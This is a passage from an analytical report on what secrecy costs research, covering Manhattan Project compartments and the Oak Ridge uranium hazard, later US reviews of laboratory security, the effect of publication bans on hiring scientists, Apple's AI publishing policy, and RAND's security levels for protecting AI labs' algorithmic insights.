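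That would be a ninefold increase. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives a smaller one. Archer thinks Feynman probably briefed the operators in April 1945, and reports that output rose from less than one problem a month to 12 problems in the four months from April to July. Both accounts put the later rate at three a month, but Feynman's figure for the earlier rate is probably too low, because the group had completed eight problems in about nine months by the end of 1944. Output therefore seems to have risen three- or fourfold.

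Several other things had changed. In November 1944 the group began using new IBM machines that could multiply three numbers at once, and two of the machines could also divide. In January 1945 Feynman took over from Stanley Frankel, who had helped set up the group but had become absorbed in experimenting with the machines. Both changes came before the briefing, so they can't easily explain a sudden jump in April, but they make any comparison with 1944 misleading. The group had also completed nothing in March 1945, so output would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. The first test of a bomb was only three months away, which gave everyone more reason to hurry.

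Archer attributes a major part of the increase to a change in method. Each problem was a pack of cards that went from machine to machine, so some machines were always idle. The group began to run up to three problems at once, using a different color of card for each. Archer credits the operators with finding such improvements after they learned what they were working on, though a manager could have ordered this one without telling anyone about the bomb. If the operators would not have found the improvements without knowing, secrecy had slowed the laboratory's work for months.

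Shortly before the test, understanding the calculation seems to have helped the operators correct mistakes without stopping the main work. Previously, when somebody found a mistake, the group had gone back and repeated the work from that point. The operators noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighboring cards in each cycle, so they recalculated a small pack of about 10 cards around the mistake while the full pack of 50 continued, and then put the corrected cards back. Someone who had learned only which holes to punch could hardly have seen that this would work.

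However, the operators could have found this method without knowing that the calculation was for an atomic bomb, as long as they knew how it worked. A laboratory may be able to explain how a task works without revealing its purpose, but it would then lose any effort people make because they believe in that purpose. In wartime, that effort was probably considerable.

Another group at Los Alamos sped up without the briefing that the soldiers later received. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the procedure with a room of women using mechanical calculators. The work went much faster when each woman did one step and passed a card to the next than when each did every step herself. The women matched the speed that the scientists expected from the machines, although they tired after a while. Better organization alone could evidently produce large gains, so we can't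 credit the soldiers' whole improvement to the end of secrecy.

### The hazard at Oak Ridge

Ignorance at Oak Ridge could have killed people. Staff were learning to purify uranium and measure how much of the rare form it contained, but kept getting the measurements wrong despite instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The army objected at first because its policy was to keep everything Los Alamos knew in one place. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way.

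Enough purified uranium in one place starts a chain reaction. The army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and makes them much more effective. Feynman recalls that a reaction in water needs less than a tenth of the usual amount, perhaps only a hundredth, and that the radiation would kill people nearby.

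Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with the results. The storage was even worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes in two rooms on either side of the same wall. The remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff at Oak Ridge only what to do, without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding the reasons for them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The colonel agreed. The staff then formed groups to do their own calculations, and the engineers began to redesign their plants.

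Before Segrè's visit, no one who understood the physics had seen the plant. Rules sent from Los Alamos might have covered the containers that Segrè noticed, but not the boxes behind the wall, which somebody had to find on site. Measures of how fast people work don't capture a danger like this, so a compartment may seem harmless until there is an accident. It is uncertain how close Oak Ridge came to one. The plant had only tiny amounts of purified uranium at the time, and the story comes from Feynman's recollections long after the war.

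### Fast work and successful spies

Goldberg notes that the scientists at Los Alamos designed and built their weapons in less than three years. The compartments therefore did not stop the project, but a project with enough money and talent can finish quickly even if it wastes a lot of time. If secrecy slowed the work by 5 percent, it added less than two months over three years, which nobody could now separate from delays in building the plants or producing the uranium.

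Other countries' programs don't offer a fair comparison. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), reports that the German government failed to settle on a coherent strategy, that Britain lacked the resources for a full program while fighting for survival, and that Japan was running short of materials. Any of these differences could have mattered more than how freely scientists talked.

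Critics of secrecy can point out that it failed to stop some spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, drove secrets to Santa Fe for the Soviet Union. Richard Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory, once borrowed Fuchs's car without suspecting anything. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

But Fuchs worked at the site where scientists could talk freely, so his success could mean either that secrecy doesn't work or that Los Alamos had too little of it. In the earlier example of an open laboratory with 100 researchers, one insider could leak everything. The compartments at other sites may have kept other spies from learning more than they did. To judge how well the compartments worked, we would have to know what those spies failed to get and how long the Soviet program would have taken without stolen information.

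A proper test of secrecy's effects would compare two similar projects, only one of which let staff at different sites talk to each other. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are too different for this comparison, because Los Alamos designed a weapon and Oak Ridge produced material for it.

### The 1970 review of military secrecy

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the secrecy of military research. The physicist Frederick Seitz led it, and its members included Edward Teller, who had worked under wartime secrecy rules at Los Alamos. The Defense Science Board (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year when the information is vital. It noted that Britain and China had developed hydrogen bombs without much delay despite elaborate American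 and Soviet efforts to keep the technology secret.

These guesses give a rough limit on how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose a weapon takes five years to develop and secrecy sets a rival back by one year. If secrecy also adds a year to the American program, the United States gains no lead. The program would then be doing five years of work in six, so the break-even slowdown is about 17 percent. If secrecy sets the rival back by only three months, the break-even slowdown is about 5 percent.

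The task force believed that several fields had gained from openness. America's lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after the government declassified it in the mid-1950s. The task force also doubted that transistors would have developed so successfully in secret.

These examples are suggestive, but none has a comparison case. A government may declassify a field just as it becomes commercially promising, when progress would have sped up anyway. Some of the progress also probably came from companies that never had access to the secret work. But unlike a company, a government that wants the whole country to advance has to count what outsiders miss as its own loss.

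The task force was particularly critical of "special access" rules, which restrict a program to selected people among those with security clearances. It thought these rules were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs, because they keep out people who might contribute ideas. It had examined only one such program, Eighth Card, and concluded that special access should never have applied to it.

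The task force pointed out that most of the best scientists worked full-time on secret research during the Second World War, so even a closed program could draw on a good variety of people. By 1970 many of the best scientists had little or no connection with military work, and secret laboratories were having trouble recruiting. The Manhattan Project may therefore make strict compartments look less harmful than they are in peacetime. The US Air Force later developed its first stealth aircraft under special access rules. The total spent on guards, clearances and secure buildings for such a program would not measure the harm that worried the task force, which is that the designers miss advice they could have received.

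Some members thought that complete openness would benefit the country in the long run, but the group agreed it was impractical. It recommended leaving research and early development mostly open while protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. The government could then reduce the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent and guard the rest more carefully. This approach makes sense if outside ideas help most in early research and finished designs are the most useful thing to steal. It is less helpful when a rival can use a research result directly, without a factory.

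The task force's members all had backgrounds in science and engineering, so they may have noticed lost research more readily than prevented theft. Their figures are informed guesses, and they did not consider what security cost in money or estimate how much faster military research would have gone with fewer secrets.

### The 2002 review of the energy laboratories

About thirty years later, two scandals at Los Alamos led to another review. Officials suspected a physicist there of giving nuclear secrets to China but never proved it. Then in May 2000 two hard drives with weapons information went missing and turned up more than a month later in an area that investigators had already searched twice. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, responded with new security rules at all of them, including those that did no secret work.

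John Hamre, who chaired the commission that reviewed these rules, wrote in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they had lowered morale, especially at the weapons laboratories. Scientists came to believe that security staff cared more about showing compliance than about protecting secrets, while security staff felt they could not trust scientists without detailed rules. Hamre thought this distrust damaged security as well as research, since security staff need scientists to tell them what is worth protecting.

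The Commission on Science and Security complained that "poorly engineered security procedures" at the Department of Energy were undermining creativity and innovation, as quoted in Secrecy News' *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002). The commission also found that the department's security spending had no underlying rationale and did not take into account how security measures hindered science. Paper-based procedures burdened scientists and managers with unnecessary administrative work. The commission's summary of its findings does not estimate how much research the department lost as a result.

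The commission's instructions may have influenced its conclusions. The energy secretary had asked it to reject the idea that more security necessarily means worse science, and to look for ways to improve both. Hamre compares the secret work to a few islands in an ocean of open science, and argues for guarding the islands well instead of guarding the whole ocean. If he is right, the department could have avoided some of the harm without exposing any secrets, by lifting strict rules from work that didn't need them. His argument offers little evidence of how strict rules affect the secret work itself.

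### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

The best-documented cost comes from a sudden shutdown rather than from everyday secrecy. In July 2004 a laser partially blinded a student at Los Alamos who was not wearing eye protection, and the laboratory reported two classified computer disks missing. The director suspended all noncritical work. Almost all low-risk work, such as administration, resumed within about a month. Most of the riskiest work, including work with classified disks, resumed between October and the following February.

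Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown. Los Alamos cost more than $1.5 billion a year to run, so the two estimates equal at most about 8 and 25 percent of a year's budget.

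GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains the difference with an imaginary unit that costs $10,000 a day in labor. The unit's staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderately risky work and 10 percent on the riskiest work.

| Stage of the shutdown | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by the agency's method |
|---|---|---|
| No work has resumed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
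| Low-risk work has resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Only the riskiest work is still suspended | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory counted only the share of work that was still suspended, while the agency counted a whole unit until all of its work had resumed, so the agency's figure included many people who were back at their normal jobs. The laboratory also left out support services that had resumed but were serving suspended programs. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. Neither figure specifically included the later cost of fixing 3,047 safety and security problems that staff found during the shutdown.

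The agency asked the laboratory to work out afterwards how employees had spent their time. The laboratory answered that this would take more than 16,000 hours, cost about $1.6 million, and probably not give a more accurate result. GAO recommended that laboratories create separate accounting codes for any future shutdown, so employees can record the hours as they work them.

Even accurate labor costs would be a poor measure of lost research. Some scientists who could not run experiments during the shutdown wrote papers or caught up on projects they had put off. Managers told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the nuclear weapons programs changed only one major delivery date. But some of the weapons programs kept to their schedules by leaving less time to analyze tests or change a design, which can increase the risk of later problems.

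Secrecy was only one reason for the shutdown. In the 15 months before it, the laboratory had a series of accidents that included burns, electric shocks and exposure to plutonium. GAO did not divide the cost between safety and security, and could not have done so from the laboratory's records.

Figures from other sites better isolate the cost of security. The Department of Energy ordered all its facilities to stop work with the most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had accounted for every one. Almost all resumed within six weeks. Facilities other than Los Alamos reported costs of $13.2 million, mainly for taking inventory, destroying unused disks, writing procedures and training staff. GAO could not verify these figures, and some offices reported no cost because they considered the work part of their normal duties.

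The two missing disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified records to hide the mistake. The more items a laboratory has to track, the more often such mistakes will cause alarm. Los Alamos had more than 80,000 classified disks and drives in late 2003. At an invented rate of one false alarm a year for every 20,000 items, that would mean at least four a year. By March 2005 the laboratory had reduced the number of items to 20,000, which would mean one a year. Guarding fewer secrets, as the Defense Science Board had recommended, can make security less disruptive as well as more effective.

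The shutdown did not end the laboratory's security problems. In 2006 a contractor's employee unlawfully removed classified information, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The new controls may have prevented other thefts, but the number is unknown.

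## Does secrecy make researchers harder to hire and keep?

Secrecy makes some researchers more expensive to hire, especially those who rate their own ability highly, but many people who want industrial research jobs would give up publishing without asking for more pay. The best evidence comes from young biologists and doctoral students rather than AI researchers. It is less clear that secrecy drives people away once they have joined, because researchers who can't publish may also find it harder to get other jobs.

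### What biologists gave up in pay

A company that lets its scientists publish could pay them less than a secretive one would, if they value publishing enough to accept a lower salary. But if openness makes research more productive and the scientists get a share of the gain, it could pay them more. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to find out which effect is stronger.

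Comparing average salaries at open and secretive employers can't show whether secrecy makes researchers harder to hire and keep, because the best scientists may get both high pay and the freedom to publish. In an invented example, each of two candidates would earn a sixth less at an employer that allows publishing.

| | Offers without publishing | Offers with publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidate | $120,000 | $100,000 and $100,000 |
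| Weaker candidate | $60,000 and $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Average offer | $80,000 | $83,333 |

If we compare only the offers made to the same person, which holds ability constant, open employers pay a sixth less. They seem to pay more across all the offers only because most of their offers went to the stronger candidate.

Stern therefore surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc at leading universities and medical centers and looking for a long-term job. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. Stern asked about the salary, whether researchers could publish, how strongly the employer encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their existing projects.

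*Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), reports that science-oriented employers appeared to pay slightly more across all the offers Stern studied, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, science-oriented employers offered roughly 17 percent less (about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale). A secretive employer therefore had to offer about 21 percent more than a science-oriented one to hire the same scientist.

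The pattern was similar when Stern left out university jobs, which differ from company jobs in many ways besides publishing. The method also assumes that all the offers were equally serious, but an employer that doesn't much want a candidate might offer little. This is less of a worry because Stern found that accepted and rejected offers looked alike.

Other differences between employers are harder to rule out. If companies that allow publishing also tend to have better colleagues or more secure jobs, scientists may have accepted lower pay partly for those benefits. Stern's survey included questions about such differences, but no survey covers all of them. The estimate also combines several freedoms, so a company that forbids publishing but lets researchers pursue their own projects might need to pay only a smaller premium.

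Under Stern's model, a company may lose more by becoming secretive than the difference in pay. For example, suppose a scientist values publishing at $30,000 a year, and openness makes the scientist's work worth $20,000 more to the company. If the scientist can bargain for half of that gain, an open company pays $30,000 less because it allows publishing and $10,000 more for the scientist's share of the gain, so the salary is $20,000 lower. A company that bans publishing must pay that extra $20,000 and also loses $20,000 worth of work. The ban therefore costs it $40,000 per scientist, twice the difference in pay, minus whatever it saves by keeping its results from competitors.

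### Who would give up publishing for free?

The premium averages about a fifth, but not every scientist wants one. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay.

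According to Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the study, people named the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. The difference between a person's answers is how much publishing is worth to them. A few people seemed to regard writing papers as a burden.

Researchers vary widely in how much extra pay they would want to give up publishing, so the cost of a publication ban depends on how many people a company needs. Suppose there are ten equally good candidates. Four don't care about publishing, five would want an extra 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of salary to give it up, and one would refuse at any salary. A company that needs four people pays nothing extra. To fill seven posts it must offer 20 percent more, and if it pays everyone alike, the four who don't care about publishing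 get the raise too. A small secretive team may therefore recruit easily at first but have to raise everyone's pay each time it expands.

Scientists who thought highly of their own ability, and those from top institutions, put a higher price on publishing. They also expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish. Sauermann and Roach (2011) conclude in their working paper of the same title that more able scientists cost no less to hire than others at a company that allows publishing, and cost more at one that restricts it. A company can avoid paying this premium by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it may end up with weaker researchers.

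*The Price of Silence* goes further and argues that companies are unlikely to recruit top scientists unless they let them publish. The survey doesn't quite establish this, because respondents may misjudge their own ability and can demand a high salary in a questionnaire without risking a job offer. Stern's study used real offers but covered only 66 biologists.

The reasons people gave for publishing suggest which researchers a company could compensate in other ways. People wanted more pay to give up publishing if they valued recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money. A patent may satisfy someone who wants recognition, because other scientists increasingly respect patents, but it won't satisfy someone who wants the result to be freely available.

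Sorting also explains part of the gap between university and company salaries. In *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016), the gap shrinks from 28 to 13 percent after adjusting for personal characteristics and for who chooses which kind of job. The remaining gap reflects much more than publishing, since company and university jobs also differ in their duties.

### Publishing can also help people leave

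Williams points out that Stern's biologists may have accepted lower pay to build a list of papers to show later employers, rather than out of love for science. In that case, part of the salary they gave up was an investment they would expect to get back.

An employer that lets scientists publish might have to pay them more later. Suppose an open company hires a scientist for $100,000 a year, when a secretive one would have had to pay $120,000. After three years the open company has saved $60,000, but the scientist's papers have attracted an offer of $180,000, which the company matches. If the scientist would still be earning $120,000 at the secretive company, the saving is gone after one more year.

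A publication ban can make researchers harder to hire but easier to keep, because competitors can't easily judge work they haven't seen. However, candidates who foresee this will ask for more money at the start or go elsewhere. People who can't show other employers what they have done may put in less effort, as American inventors apparently did when state laws changed in employers' favor. A ban also does less to keep researchers in a field where a few companies constantly hire from each other, because former colleagues know who is good without reading any papers.

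### Losing touch with outside science

Publication limits can also affect the work of people who don't mind them. A company that shares nothing may have less contact with university scientists and learn of their discoveries later. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) studied this in the pharmaceutical industry. They measured a company's connection to outside science by how often its scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers.

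Cockburn and Henderson's working paper *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997) found that better-connected companies did better at discovering drugs, as measured by the number of important patents per dollar of research. Differences in connection corresponded to differences in productivity of as much as 30 percent.

The drug AZT, the first approved treatment for HIV, is an example of what such contact can produce. A publicly funded researcher first made it in the 1960s as a possible cancer treatment, and it then went unused for years. The company Burroughs Wellcome later sent it, with about a dozen other compounds, to the US National Institutes of Health, which had a test for activity against HIV. A company that never shared its compounds with outsiders would have needed its own test.

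The correlation can't prove that publishing made the drug companies more productive. University scientists may prefer to work with companies that already do good research. Well-connected companies also employed more star scientists and considered researchers' standing among outside scientists when deciding promotions. Either practice might have raised productivity even without joint papers. Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to rely heavily on their estimate of the effect's size.

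Isolation also doesn't always prevent good research. The Soviet government restricted which scientists could contact Western colleagues, where they could travel and publish, and what foreign research they could read. Williams summarizes a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), who found that Soviet and American mathematicians almost never wrote papers together before 1990 and specialized in quite different fields. Even so, Soviet work was strong enough to disrupt American mathematics when the barriers fell. But the Soviet Union had a large mathematical community whose members could talk to each other, and a company laboratory of a few hundred people depends more on outsiders.

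How much an AI lab gains from outside contact depends on what outsiders know. If the most important methods are mostly other companies' secrets, university researchers have less to offer on those methods, and a lab loses less by cutting itself off. Each time a lab stops publishing, the next one loses a little less by doing the same.

### Why Apple let its researchers publish

Apple strictly banned its AI researchers from publishing, then dropped the ban. 9to5Mac reports that in 2015 Apple's researchers could attend conferences, but they didn't present papers and named their employer only if asked. Graham Taylor, who taught machine learning at the University of Guelph, said new recruits couldn't announce their jobs on Twitter or LinkedIn.

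Yoshua Bengio thought the strongest researchers would avoid an employer that banned publishing. He said they ask who their colleagues would be, whether they could remain part of the scientific community, and how much freedom they would have. A ban on publishing most directly affects the second. As a professor, though, Bengio probably knew more people who cared about papers than people who didn't. Apple's ban evidently didn't stop it from recruiting, since AppleInsider reported that it was still hiring dozens of AI staff at the time, but the ban may have affected how good the recruits were.

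In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at a leading AI conference that the company would start publishing its AI research. The aim was to attract and keep top researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). The new policy also let staff talk to academics about their work, according to AppleInsider's *Apple AI researchers gagged no more, now allowed to publish*. Apple released its first AI paper the same month.

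The announcement supports the explanation that Apple had trouble hiring, and is better evidence than an outsider's complaint because Apple gave up some of its secrecy to solve the problem. Fortune (2016) adds that the ban had led some people to doubt the quality of Apple's AI research. A company that publishes nothing can't easily show that its research is good, which makes it less attractive even to candidates who don't want to publish.

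This is still a single case, and we can't tell from it how many people had turned Apple down or how many joined because of the change. Apple also didn't have to reveal its most valuable work. A company can publish results that competitors can't use and withhold the rest. That may satisfy researchers who want some papers to their name, but not those whose best work stays secret.

### Do pay and computing power now matter more?

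In 2016, Apple was competing for staff with Google and other companies that published regularly, but Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tightened its own publication rules since 2025. A publication ban hurts hiring most when competitors don't have one. If every leading lab restricts publishing, researchers who dislike the rules can't escape them by changing labs, and no lab has to pay more than the others to compensate. The first lab to relax its rules might then gain many recruits, as Apple presumably hoped to.

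Delaying a paper is milder than forbidding it, but scientists give most of the credit to whoever publishes first. Suppose competitors independently reach the same result once every two years on average. If a lab holds its paper back for six months, the chance that someone else publishes first is 1 − e^−0.25, or 22 percent. In a crowded field where competitors reach it twice a year, the chance is 1 − e^−1, or 63 percent. A six-month delay that may be only a nuisance to some researchers can therefore be close to a ban for those in crowded fields.

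High pay already draws many computer scientists away from universities. *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts the median expected salary of new doctorates in computer and information sciences at $180,000 in industry and $70,000 in postdoctoral research. A computer scientist who chooses a postdoc gives up 61 percent of the industry salary, compared with 40 percent in psychology. The biologists in Stern's study gave up about 17 percent to work for a science-oriented employer. If computer scientists value openness about as much, few would choose a university for openness alone.

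But the pay gap between industry and universities doesn't show how much extra a secretive company must pay to compete with an open one. That depends on whether researchers with higher salaries want more money to give up publishing. If a researcher would give it up for a fixed $30,000 a year, the sum hardly matters to a company that pays $1 million. If the researcher wants 21 percent of salary, as Stern's estimate implies, the same company must pay an extra $210,000. The second case is plausible, because people who are already rich have less use for another dollar and may want a lot of money to give up something they enjoy.

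Very high pay may also attract people who mind secrecy least, since Sauermann and Roach found that those who cared more about money placed a lower dollar value on publishing. A lab that hires this way might get few complaints about its rules but lose staff readily when a competitor offers more.

Computing power could matter as much to researchers as pay. University researchers are free to publish but often can't afford the largest experiments, which a company may let them run on the condition that they keep the results secret. Someone who mainly wants to learn how large AI systems work may choose the company even without a higher salary. Access to computing power therefore helps labs recruit from universities, but it gives no lab an advantage over another that has just as much.

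Someone could find out how AI researchers now weigh these things by repeating Stern's study among people with offers from several labs and recording the publication rules and computing budget in each offer.

### When the premium is worth paying

Whether a lab should pay researchers to accept secrecy also depends on how close their work is to a product. In a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), which Williams explains, scientists want control over their research, and a company that takes that control must pay them more. The model is about control rather than publishing, but the same reasoning applies to anything researchers want to be paid to give up.

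Suppose a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed, and each stage has a 50 percent chance. If we ignore the cost of later stages, success in the first stage is worth $10 billion × 0.5^9, or about $20 million, because nine stages remain. An attempt at the first stage is therefore worth about $10 million, while an attempt at the last is worth $5 billion. If secrecy adds $1 million to the wages for one stage, the extra wages equal about 10 percent of the expected gain at the first stage and 0.02 percent at the last.

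This favors open early research and closed late research, much as the Defense Science Board recommended for the military in 1970. The model also implies that companies should take over sooner when the final product is worth more, or when scientists care less about their freedom. A new method for training AI models may be very valuable and need only a few more steps before it improves a product. For such work, the expense of paying salaries a fifth higher is small compared with what the secret is worth. Losing outside ideas and the people who refuse to join is probably a greater worry than the wage bill.

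### Waiting for clearance and excluding foreigners

Money helps less when security rules delay a new employee or exclude a candidate. A government clearance is stricter than ordinary company screening because it requires an official background investigation and, in the United States, normally citizenship.

Waiting does more harm to a lab that hires quickly. If the wait is six months, for example, a lab of 100 people that replaces 10 of them each year has five recruits waiting at any time (10 × 0.5). If it also adds 50 people a year, it has 30 waiting. A weapons laboratory with a stable staff can tolerate a delay that would seriously hold back a fast-growing AI company.

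Some recruits take other jobs while they wait to be vetted. If a tenth of those still waiting leave each month, 47 percent are gone after six months (1 − 0.9^6). If the strongest candidates have more offers and leave at twice that rate, the lab loses 74 percent of them. Vetting can therefore lower the quality of a lab's staff even when it rejects nobody. Letting recruits start on unrestricted work reduces both losses, provided the lab has useful work of that kind.

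Excluding foreign nationals permanently narrows the pool of candidates. Suppose a lab wants the ten best of 100 candidates, half of whom are foreign, and ability doesn't depend on nationality. If it excludes the foreign candidates, it can expect to hire only five of the top ten, and must fill the other places mostly with people ranked between 11th and 20th. If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, even that modest drop in ability could mean significantly fewer of them.

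Researchers who move abroad for work may also be better than average. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that those who went there had published more papers before they left, and received more citations, than other Soviet mathematicians. A rule against hiring immigrants would have excluded this more productive group.

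A lab that excludes people loses less than everything they would have produced, because someone else takes the job. According to Williams, after the Soviet mathematicians arrived, Americans who worked in the same fields each published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than Americans whose fields had little Soviet competition. From 1992 to 2008 that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of an American mathematician's average output. Some of the newcomers' work therefore replaced work that Americans would otherwise have published. A lab that hires only citizens would get some of that work back, but not the methods the Soviet mathematicians had developed in fields where few Americans worked.

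## What do AI labs restrict, and what would stricter security demand?

AI labs disclose little about how they restrict their own researchers, but RAND's framework describes in detail what strict security would demand. At its highest level, researchers in the most sensitive compartments would each be limited to one compartment, would work at a secure site, and could never work from home. The framework doesn't estimate how much this would slow them down. The size of that slowdown is also changing, because AI systems now do part of the research.

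### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

A lab can keep model weights in one place. RAND's earlier framework for weights, which also has five levels, requires them to stay on servers, not laptops, from the second level upward. Because the weights are so large, they also take a long time to steal if the lab limits how fast its servers can send data out. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 1 terabyte, which would take almost 12 days to copy at 1 megabyte per second.

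Algorithmic insights include ideas about how to train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power for the same result.

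A valuable idea can be very short. Experts who advised RAND said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't assume that its best ideas are too complicated to steal.

A lab can't confine an insight to the people who found it, because engineers have to know a technique to use it. An idea that improves every model is worth most when every team applies it, and by then it is in many people's code, notes and chat messages.

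Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight, of which 38 come from the framework for weights. Five of the six new ones depend on somebody seeing, hearing or remembering something. A spy can plant a microphone, or watch a screen through a window or over a shoulder. A spy can also hire a former employee, who still remembers the work after returning their laptop, or draw a researcher into a friendly technical conversation at a conference. The researcher may not realize which details are secret.

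Stolen insights are harder to use than stolen weights. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs engineers, data and a lot of computing power to use a stolen training method. Some insights also lose their value within weeks, because another lab finds them or something better replaces them, so it makes little sense to take a month to build a compartment around them.

### What labs do now

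Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading AI developers "might already be implementing" the measures at ISL1 and ISL2, though they did not survey the companies. This doesn't quite fit with their worked example of "current best practice", which is ISL1, where a company encrypts its messages and checks who logs in but lets any employee read any team's files. They describe the need-to-know rule at ISL2 as a real departure from the open culture at many organizations. If the example is typical, the average AI lab is more like Google before 2019 than like Apple.

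Some labs may have gone further and divided their information into compartments. Security staff at leading AI companies told RAND they were increasingly worried that internal AI tools would show people information from compartments they aren't allowed to access.

Publication limits are easier to see from outside than internal restrictions, but they show only what a lab keeps from the public. A lab can stop publishing altogether and still let its own researchers discuss everything.

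### One question at five levels of security

A story about a fictional company illustrates what RAND's levels would change. One team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, on another team, has to decide which training data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Chen gets her answer |
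|---|---|---|
| No compartments | None in particular | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | She opens the other team's files and reads the recipe |
| ISL2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | The owner of the other compartment approves a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
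| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a storage device |

Chen needs no one's help at ISL1, but at ISL5 she needs help from at least four people, including the clerk who passes on her request. She also doesn't know who works in the other compartment.

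RAND gives no waiting times, but delays would add up if each answer led to another question. If each exchange took two working days, five questions in a row would take two weeks, while two colleagues talking in person could get through them in an hour.

A summary also contains only what its author thinks Chen needs. That may be enough for choosing data, since her question is clear. It is less useful if the recipe contains a mistake that only a data specialist would notice, because she can't ask about something she has never seen. The army had the same problem at Oak Ridge, where the staff could not store uranium safely until someone explained the physics.

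### What the lower levels ask of researchers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL1 and ISL2 impose a minimal burden. This seems right for most of the measures, such as encrypting laptops, limiting browser extensions and closing the accounts of people who leave. The claim is more doubtful for the need-to-know rule. When Google adopted that rule, some employees became afraid to open other teams' documents.

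At ISL2, managers decide case by case what to pass on. Chen's manager may forward her request within minutes or may prefer not to bother the other team. ISL3 could be easier for employees in this respect, because each compartment has a written list of who may enter. Employees who can look up what they are allowed to read have less reason to avoid everything.

In other ways ISL3 is much stricter. Compartments have code names that reveal nothing about their contents, and employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each one. The company bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research and restricts screenshots and copying between programs. It also inspects desks and whiteboards, and reviews outside software before researchers can use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect "noticeable constraints on operational flexibility", though they point out that defense contractors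 already work this way.

Requiring a security review of outside software before researchers can use it could be one of the more annoying rules. AI researchers rely heavily on free software that strangers write and update, and a thief can hide malicious code in it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unfamiliar packages a year and keeps two. If each review takes three days, the researcher waits 60 days in total, 54 of them for packages they discard. The researcher can do other work during the reviews, but will probably try fewer packages.

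ISL3 also requires software that detects unusual transfers of information. In the story, Chen's request sets off an alert because her team and the other team have never exchanged anything. A thief collecting secrets from many compartments would set off the same alert, but so would two researchers who had just discovered a common interest. The laboratories that moved in Paris gained most from new contacts like theirs. If a lab forms 200 new links between compartments in a year and one of them is a theft, 199 of the 200 alerts concern ordinary research. These false alerts do little harm if the transfer goes ahead while someone checks it, but much more if the transfer has to wait.

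### What the higher levels would change

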